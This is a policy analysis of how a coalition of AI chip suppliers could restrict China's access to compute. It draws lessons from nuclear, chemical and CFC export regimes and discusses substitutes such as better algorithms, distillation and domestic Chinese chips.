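One of the better lessons AI chip suppliers can take from the nuclear suppliers' club is to sell a service instead of the equipment, provided they control the data centre. Enrichment services worked as a control because the centrifuges stood in the supplier's own country or an ally's. Much of the Chinese rental business, however, used chips owned by third companies in South-East Asia. Washington could not simply switch those chips off, and it could influence their owners mainly by threatening to cut off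 future supplies. A club of chip suppliers would have far more control if its members' own companies ran the machines, preferably in member countries.

Rental also doesn't remove the problem of identifying dangerous use. A cloud company can stop a customer only after it notices something wrong, so the club should refuse to rent to anyone who could do unacceptable damage before then. That rules out the Chinese army. With a Chinese internet company, the worst realistic outcome may be that it trains a good model which its government later uses. A club that aims to slow China's progress might reasonably find that unacceptable, while one mainly worried about terrorists would have less reason to object.

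If members accept a customer, they should prefer renting it computing power to selling it chips. Renting brings in money, leaves no chips with the customer and lets members cut off the service later. That leverage weakens if members use it carelessly, because a customer that expects to lose its service will pay more for its own chips, as Iran did for centrifuges.

BIS has to decide by 17 February how to treat the data centres that already have large Chinese tenants. If it refuses every licence, it will give up the chance to meter the service and withdraw it later. It could instead license some of the data centres for a year at a time, on condition that they report monthly use, let outside auditors check who their customers are and cut off any customer who lied.

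## What can take the place of the chips a club withholds?

A company that can neither buy nor rent enough of the club's AI chips can adopt methods that need less compute, copy what another developer's model has learned, or buy chips from makers outside the club. Buyers of nuclear and chemical goods looked for similar alternatives when suppliers refused them. CFC makers also found substitutes, but those helped governments reach an agreement.

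### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of AI performance. If it improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

If the number of operations needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 3³) in three years. That would undo much of the effect of the November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. The 758 H100s that fit under the limit would take 10.5 years to produce that result today, but less than five months in late 2029.

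Threefold a year is near the middle of the published estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, which compare how much compute or money models from different years needed for the same performance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead trained small models with the public methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they improved efficiency about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

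| What researchers compared | Evidence | Yearly gain (likely range) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model | 231 models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Compute to train an image classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Price of running an open-weight model, adjusted for cheaper hardware | Models with equal scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
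| Compute to train a small language model | Patel and Han's experiments | 1.9-fold |

The ranges are wide, and the true uncertainty is probably wider. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some statistical assumptions could move some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the 758 H100s would finish the run in half an hour by late 2029, and controls on chips would be nearly pointless. At 3-fold, just over eight years would pass before a single H100 could complete the run in a year.

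### Why the best-supplied developers stay ahead

Better algorithms also help developers who have plenty of chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware also got cheaper. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

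Suppose a leading developer can spend 10²⁷ operations on training a model and a follower only 10²⁵. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, the follower can match the leader's original model after 4.2 years. By then the leader, without buying any new chips, can train a model that would have taken 10²⁹ operations with the old methods, so the ratio between them is still 100 to 1.

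Pilz and colleagues list conditions under which the leader's advantage shrinks. The most important for a chip club is a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvements add little. Some weapons work could have a similar ceiling. If a model is good enough to design a lethal agent, a rival's better model doesn't make the agent less lethal and may not be able to find a cure.

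Their basic model also assumes that everyone gets new algorithms at the same time, which favours the follower. But leading companies now publish little about their methods. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Do the gains depend on having many chips?

Some methods work better the more compute a developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold in total, and others, based on published results, added less than another 10-fold.

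They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the large training runs of 2023 accounts for much of the missing gain. The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together make up 88 percent of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale.

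The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so applying their results to frontier models is a large extrapolation. If the extrapolation is roughly right, developers with few chips have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates imply, and a club has less reason to worry about small clusters.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) seem at first to find the opposite. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, or around sevenfold a year. This drop occurred in small models.

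The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Mertens and colleagues count only the compute for a model's own training run, so their measure of a developer's efficiency includes any gain from "teacher models", larger models whose outputs help to train a smaller one. Microsoft, which they rate as the most efficient developer, trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Some of the 50-fold gain therefore probably came from copying larger models that someone else had already paid for, rather than from better algorithms.

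Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The training compute of the best model in their data rose almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. A country that relied on better algorithms alone would fall behind rivals who had the same algorithms and also increased their compute fivefold each year.

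Developers also need chips to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a country with the same labour as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress about 35 percent as fast (0.1^0.45). The exponents are assumptions, and the country could still learn from whatever its rival published.

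DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that did well with few chips. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's V3 took on H800s. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at large scale, so a company with a few dozen chips could not have got the same benefit. The figure for V3 also leaves out the experiments before the final run.

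### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that could mean progress has become much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

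This does not mean algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). That would produce a sharp bend without a lasting change in the rate of progress.

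The measure may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the fast period covers only a few months. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from this stage.

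The implications for a club depend on whether chips or algorithms caused the fall. If OpenAI mostly used more compute, the data are further evidence that withholding chips works. If it mostly found better algorithms, others could eventually train equally good models with fewer chips, though they would first have to rediscover or steal the methods. Figures for the compute used for each model would help settle this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests a more useful test, in which companies train models using their new algorithms and the previous year's compute. From the result, a club could also estimate how much a developer with no new chips could gain.

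A club could also try to restrict algorithms, but this would have little chance of success without limits on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence for this view. A developer with a growing number of chips would keep getting more out of the methods it already knew.

### Copying a finished model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of its training without needing the chips that trained it. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American models on sale, and further behind the models American companies have not released. OpenAI's loss data, for instance, include an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2.

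Open weights help other restricted buyers more than they help China. A terrorist group or a small pariah state can download a Chinese model even if every chip supplier refuses to sell to it. Refusing chips to the Chinese developer may delay its next release, but won't remove the models already on the internet.

Chinese companies can copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a test of this method. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model by reinforcement learning and another on examples written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The copy trained on R1's examples solved 73 percent of the problems in an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

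Distillation also needs very little compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens. Mertens and colleagues estimate training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a model that uses 37 billion weights for each token, as V3 does, one pass through the data would take:

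6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 32 × 10⁹ ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations

The 758 H100s could do this in about seven hours. A chip control would barely affect it, so the defence has to come from the company that runs the original model. That company can check its customers' identities, limit how much each account can ask, and look for thousands of accounts asking similar questions.

Copying has limits, though. The copier has to wait until the original goes on sale, needs a good model of its own to start from, and usually ends up with a weaker model. Copying helps a follower stay only a few months behind but does little to put it ahead. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

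**A copied model still needs chips to run.** A model with a trillion weights stored in 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. A small group can afford that, but a country that wants AI agents throughout its economy needs far more. At the speed assumed earlier for a 70-billion-weight model, a million agents producing 20 tokens a second each would need about 13,300 H100s. Larger models or longer chains of reasoning would need many more.

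Weights are therefore a good substitute for chips if the owner needs one capable model for a specific job, but a poor one for a country competing with the United States over how many AI workers it can run or who trains the next generation of models.

### Chips from outside the club

China can also make its own chips. Huawei, the most important producer, designs the Ascend series, and the Shanghai company SMIC fabricates most of the current ones. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, writes that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, are set to gain a much larger share of China's AI server market. This gain partly reflects how few Nvidia chips the two governments now let in, so it is weak evidence of how many chips China can make.

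Huawei's output is still small by world standards. The company reportedly planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, or 79 percent of the H100's, so 600,000 would equal around 470,000 H100s. That would be less than 2 percent of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents that the largest designers probably shipped between January and early December.

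Huawei's chips are also well behind Nvidia's in quality. According to plans Huawei announced in September 2025, its next chip, the Ascend 950, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 8,000, half that of the H100 from 2022 and less than 6 percent of Rubin's. Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. In 2025 it sold a system with 384 910Cs that had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used roughly four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a reasonable solution as long as SMIC can supply enough chips.

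Software is another obstacle, because most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model. The shortage of Nvidia chips now gives Chinese developers a strong reason to adapt their programs to Huawei's chips.

### How equipment and memory controls have slowed China

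The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its EUV machines to China. SMIC instead prints fine patterns with an older type of machine by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can add defects, so SMIC gets fewer good chips from the same plant. It started making 7-nanometre chips around 2022, about four years after TSMC. Its next process appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2025 and still fell short of one that TSMC had introduced in 2020. On this evidence, the gap has grown from about four years to more than five.

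TSMC, rather than SMIC, made the dies in some of Huawei's chips. In 2024 researchers took apart an Ascend processor and found a TSMC die, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied dealing with Huawei. CSIS estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2 million such dies, enough for a million 910Cs. Counting these as Chinese production makes the equipment controls look less effective than they have been, and the chip controls more effective.

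Memory may now be a tighter limit than processors. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November 2026, though the country's ordinary memory business was booming. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, to produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. A 910C uses eight stacks, so even that output would have supplied only 250,000 chips.

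Huawei ships high-bandwidth memory under its own name but hasn't disclosed who makes it. The Japanese technology site すまほん!! reports in *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) that Huawei will present its own design at a conference in February 2027. Going from a good design to a factory that can produce millions of working stacks takes considerable further work.

Prices suggest that Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand. They raised the price of new AI chips by as much as 50 percent in two months, according to CNews' Russian report *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). The rising cost of foreign memory is an obstacle, according to the same report. Memory prices have risen around the world, so export controls are not the only cause. But Chinese companies would be less exposed to those prices if they could buy the memory at home.

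The controls have also given China a reason to solve these problems. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips, and domestic chipmakers struggled to find customers. Now those chipmakers can sell everything they make, and the government supports them generously. Without the controls, Chinese production might well have grown more slowly, but China would have had many more chips in the meantime.

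### When substitutes helped: CFCs

CFC makers needed a substitute they could sell. DuPont had stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980 because they would have cost several times as much as CFCs and customers had no reason to switch. It restarted the work in 1986, when international limits looked likely. Once DuPont expected to have replacements, a worldwide limit became less of a threat. It would lose a cheap product but gain a market for more expensive ones, and the limit would keep foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

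The replacements also did much less damage to the ozone layer. HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, contains no chlorine, the element that destroys ozone. HCFCs, another group of replacements, contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. Many makers of spray cans switched to hydrocarbons, and electronics factories learned to clean circuit boards with water.

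The substitutes also did harm. A kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut production of HFCs too. But each new substitute helped the treaty achieve its original purpose, because it made further cuts cheaper and so easier for the parties to agree on.

If a better algorithm cuts the number of chips needed to train a weapons-design model to a tenth, more people can train one. The model is just as dangerous, because the danger comes from what it can do and not from how many chips it took to train. By contrast, a refrigerator that needed only a tenth as much CFC would benefit the ozone layer.

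The closest match to HFC-134a is access to a finished model that its developer runs, since the developer can still refuse dangerous requests. This access could make restrictions more acceptable to ordinary customers, but a government that wants to build its own AI weapons will not accept it as a substitute.

### When substitutes defeated the suppliers: Iraq and the Khan network

Iraq's secret enrichment programme is a better guide to what a determined buyer does. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to electromagnetic separation. This method sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter ions more sharply so that they can be collected separately. The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then gave it up because it needed huge amounts of electricity and labour. Much of the technology was public.

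Suppliers focused their export controls on newer enrichment methods, such as the gas centrifuge, and few people expected anyone to go back to electromagnetic separation. Iraq built most of the equipment for it themselves, using ordinary industrial goods from abroad. By January 1991 Iraq had eight of a planned 90 separators working at Tarmiya and had made less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, none of it weapons-grade.

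Huawei's method of linking hundreds of slow chips is similar in that the buyer accepted a much less efficient technology because it could get the parts and had the electricity. A club shouldn't assume that a rival will give up on a method just because no commercial company would choose it.

When foreign suppliers became more cautious about selling chemical precursors in the 1980s, Iraq built plants near Fallujah to make them from more basic substances. The simpler the chemicals Iraq bought, the harder they were to control, because more companies sold them and more industries used them. But each step back also gave Iraq another plant to build and another process to master. China faces the same problem with chips. If it can't buy finished processors, it needs chipmaking machines, and if it can't buy the best machines, it needs to learn how to make them.

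Pakistan went from being a customer of the nuclear suppliers to competing with them through the network of the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had many of the parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

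In October 2003 Western governments stopped the *BBC China*, a ship taking Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. It had bought from the A. Q. Khan network for more than six years without ever running a full enrichment plant. Complete designs and a willing seller were not enough, because Libya still needed thousands of precise parts to arrive and work together.

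Chip technology can spread in the same way. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing memory technology to CXMT. If China eventually makes more AI chips than it needs, Huawei could also sell to countries the club refuses, without a secret network. For now, Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make, so large exports are unlikely for the next few years.

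### How much time does denial buy?

Unlike the substitutes for CFCs, the substitutes for AI chips don't help a club agree on controls. Better algorithms, copied models and Chinese chips all weaken the suppliers' control, and none of them makes a dangerous model safer. Agreement is therefore unlikely to get easier as these alternatives improve. Exporters are more likely to argue that the restrictions have become pointless.

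Refusing to sell nuclear equipment does delay weapons programmes. Suppliers' refusals did not stop Pakistan, but Iraq worked on enrichment for about nine years without getting a bomb, and Libya got nowhere near one. Nobody knows how fast these programmes would have gone with open access to equipment, but Iraq is very unlikely to have chosen 1940s technology if it could have bought a centrifuge plant.

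For chips, the delay depends on the task. Suppose a state has only 1/*R* of the compute that a particular model requires, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. If the state gets no more chips, it can train the model after:

years of delay = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

| Compute the state has | 1.9-fold yearly gain | 3-fold yearly gain | 6-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of what it needs | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
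| A hundredth of what it needs | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

If chips keep arriving and the state's stock also grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's, its effective compute grows 3 × 2.6 = 7.8-fold a year, and a tenfold shortage lasts only 1.1 years. An embargo this leaky would give the club about half as much time as a complete one. Distillation or a suitable open-weight model could reduce the delay further, perhaps to nothing.

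A club that only wants to stay ahead of a rival can renew its advantage each year, because its own developers get the better algorithms too. A club that wants to prevent a fixed capability can't do this, so it needs to prepare for the capability to spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest that because developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous ability first, they should test for it, warn governments and help to build defences before others catch up. For instance, if a new model turned out to be good at finding software flaws, its developer could use it to fix important programs while rivals were still a year or two behind.

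Of the three substitutes, a club has the most influence over foreign chip production. SMIC still needs imported machines and parts, and Huawei still needs high-bandwidth memory, which no Chinese company makes in volume. A club can't withdraw algorithms that researchers already know or models that are already on the internet. Members should give priority to protecting the controls on machines, parts and memory, even if they have to sell some finished chips to keep the agreement together, because a chip sold today will be far behind the best within a few years, while a factory that can make high-bandwidth memory can supply every later generation.

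## Can a chip club hold together without a treaty and a shared aim behind it?

An agreement among suppliers is easier to hold together if they all share its aim. The controls on nuclear materials, CFCs and chemical precursors each served an aim that most governments already accepted or soon came to accept. The United States, however, controls chips mainly to keep one great power behind, and no treaty defines which AI systems a state may not build.

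| Controlled good | Treaty behind the controls | Parties today |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials and equipment | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 | 191, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Chemical weapons precursors | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | 193 |
| CFCs | Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989 | 198 |
| AI chips | None | None |

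The Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty, banned the use of chemical weapons in war before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. When the Australia Group's members gave up a sale, they were helping to enforce a rule they had accepted for themselves.

BIS says its November 2026 rule is meant to keep advanced AI from supporting weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, a purpose other governments could share. But the rule restricts companies mainly by where they are headquartered, not by what they do with the chips. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, described the strategy towards China more bluntly in December 2023: "No way are we going to let them catch up." A Dutch company that turns down a Chinese customer therefore helps the United States stay ahead, an aim the Dutch government may or may not share.

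### CoCom, a club aimed at a rival

A club aimed at a rival can last for decades without a treaty. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no founding treaty, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed good. Members often argued about the list, and some companies cheated. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

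CoCom survived such cases because its members felt threatened by the Soviet army, and most of them relied on American troops for protection. CoCom closed a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up.

CoCom is a closer precedent for the chip controls than any of the three arrangements in the table, and it suggests that a club needs a common threat more than it needs a treaty. Taiwan and Japan have their own reasons to fear China's military, but the Netherlands has much less reason to, and it controls the bottleneck that China would most like to get past.

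### Refusals that other members respect

The older clubs' no-undercut rules also help hold them together. Suppose Germany has refused to let a company sell a chemical reactor vessel to a suspicious buyer, who then asks a Japanese company for a similar one. Japan can still approve the sale, but it must consult Germany first, so it can't claim ignorance and Germany gets a chance to share what it knows.

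The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose list covers electronics, has a weaker rule. Members report the sales they refuse, but other members remain free to make them. If a member approves a sale of the more sensitive goods that is much like one another member has refused in the past three years, it has to tell the others within 60 days. So even if Russia stopped blocking changes to Wassenaar's list, a chip company whose government refused a sale could still lose the order to a competitor in another member state.

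A promise not to undercut also fails if companies can move production abroad. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to CSIS, Japanese companies then legally moved production of the restricted chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. Japan's own companies, rather than foreign competitors, had undercut its controls. A chip club would therefore need to cover factories that members' companies own abroad as well as exports from member countries.

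### The NSG's exemption for India

In 1992 the NSG's members made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear exports. India could not meet this condition because it had a weapons programme and had never joined the NPT. In 2005 the United States promised India civilian nuclear trade anyway, partly because it wanted a stronger partner to balance China. It then had to persuade the rest of the NSG to allow it.

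India offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards by 2014 and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb. The United States put heavy pressure on them, and on 6 September 2008 all 45 members approved an exemption that did not include the automatic end to trade.

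Supporters could say that the deal brought more Indian reactors under inspection. But it also gave India most of the benefits of the NPT without joining it, while countries that had given up the bomb got nothing extra. Pakistan asked Washington for the same treatment and didn't get it. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement from before it joined the NSG covered them. China has since blocked India from becoming a member of the NSG.

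The NSG survived the Indian deal, so a club can withstand a large exception for one member's partner. But the exception made the condition look negotiable and gave China an excuse to help its own partner. Chip controls are more exposed to this problem because the United States can make exceptions without anyone's consent. It needed 44 other governments to agree to the Indian deal, but in 2025 it decided alone to allow sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China. An ally that has turned away Chinese customers at Washington's request has no say in such a decision.

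### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol's founders worried that CFC factories would move to countries outside the treaty, so they restricted trade with those countries. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from non-parties. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to non-parties, or import their refrigerators and car air conditioners if these contained CFCs. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992.

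A government could escape all these bans by joining, or by showing the parties that it was keeping to the same limits without joining.

The treaty also offered poorer countries time and money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both had done by mid-1992. Rich and poor countries hold the same number of seats on the committee that spends the money. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC plants, and China officially ended production in 2007, well before its deadline.

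The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a milder form of this pressure. Since 2000 it has barred its parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, with countries outside the treaty.

Chip controls penalize outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did, but outsiders can't end the penalties by complying. A country outside the Protocol could end the trade ban against it by cutting its use of CFCs, as the members were doing. A Chinese company can't gain unrestricted access to American chips by accepting the rules that American companies follow, because the controls depend on where it is based.

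### Illegal CFC-11 and how it stopped

The treaty's largest known violation came from China, which had taken the fund's money. From about 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only half as fast as before, and in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration concluded that someone was making it again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted to making insulating foam with CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

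Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with models of the wind. They reported in 2019 that eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than it had before 2013, which was 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase.

Other governments raised the matter at the treaty's meetings but imposed no penalties. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal plants and prosecuted their owners. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, and global emissions had fallen by about a quarter.

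China had reason to act because it had promised to end production, its own law banned the chemical, and foreign scientists could measure the results. None of these reasons applies to AI chips. Smuggling them into China breaks American law, but the Chinese government never promised to prevent it, so other governments can't shame China into enforcing the rule. A smuggled chip also releases nothing that a station in South Korea could detect.

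### How American law binds foreign companies

The United States has so far relied less on its allies' agreement than on its own power over their companies, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. To send these goods to a restricted buyer or destination, the foreign maker needs a licence from BIS, just as an American exporter would. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule can apply to almost every advanced chip.

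BIS used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. BIS counts chips made on American machines as American-origin, so CSIS concludes that practically every chip in the world qualifies. The same update restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, which CSIS notes could win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

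No member of the NSG can give orders to another member's companies. Under its own rule, the United States can act faster than a group can reach consensus, and neither Russia nor any other country can veto it. That is an advantage because chips change so quickly. However, the rule works only while foreign factories need American equipment, and it gives those factories a reason to look for alternatives. An American official told Reuters in 2022 that the controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries didn't join.

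Allies have successfully resisted this kind of pressure before. In June 1982 President Reagan barred European companies from using American technology to help build a gas pipeline from Siberia. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban five months later. The United States has more leverage now, because a chip plant can't easily replace its American machines.

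### What the allies control themselves

The most important allies have adopted some controls of their own, but narrower ones than the United States has. The table draws mainly on CSIS's survey from early 2025.

| Government | Legal basis | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Public security clause in EU law | Advanced chipmaking equipment | No blacklist of companies |
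| Japan | Foreign exchange and trade law of 1949 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Blacklist covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | Law against leaking industrial technology | Transfers of sensitive know-how to China | No China-wide limit on advanced chips |
| Taiwan | Trade law and separate limits on its citizens and companies | Chips and help for China's chip industry | No equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |

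Taiwan has since gone further by adding Huawei and SMIC to its own blacklist in June 2025.

These differences affect trade even where two governments list the same machine. BIS normally presumes it will refuse a licence for China, but Japan did not adopt that presumption in 2023. The US also bars its citizens from helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even with foreign equipment, while Dutch and Japanese engineers faced no such ban.

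Slow coordination also weakened the controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced theirs in March 2023, but Japan's did not take effect until July and the Netherlands' until September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, 72 percent more than in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries.

Reluctance probably caused more of the delay than weak laws did. Dutch and Japanese companies stood to lose a great deal of business, and China was threatening retaliation. In 2022 its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that following the Americans would "not be without consequences".

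### The dispute over the MATCH Act

That tension became much worse in 2026. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to do so before the United States restricted their companies itself.

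The bill targets ASML's immersion machines, the older type that SMIC uses for its best chips. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) cites an estimate that immersion machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue this year. Even at 2025 sales levels, that would be more than €6 billion.

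The Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

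Supplier states may soon have to decide whether to hold together. In July members of Congress moved to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which China denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Faisal reports that one bill in the package Senator Tim Scott cleared on 3 December, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months.

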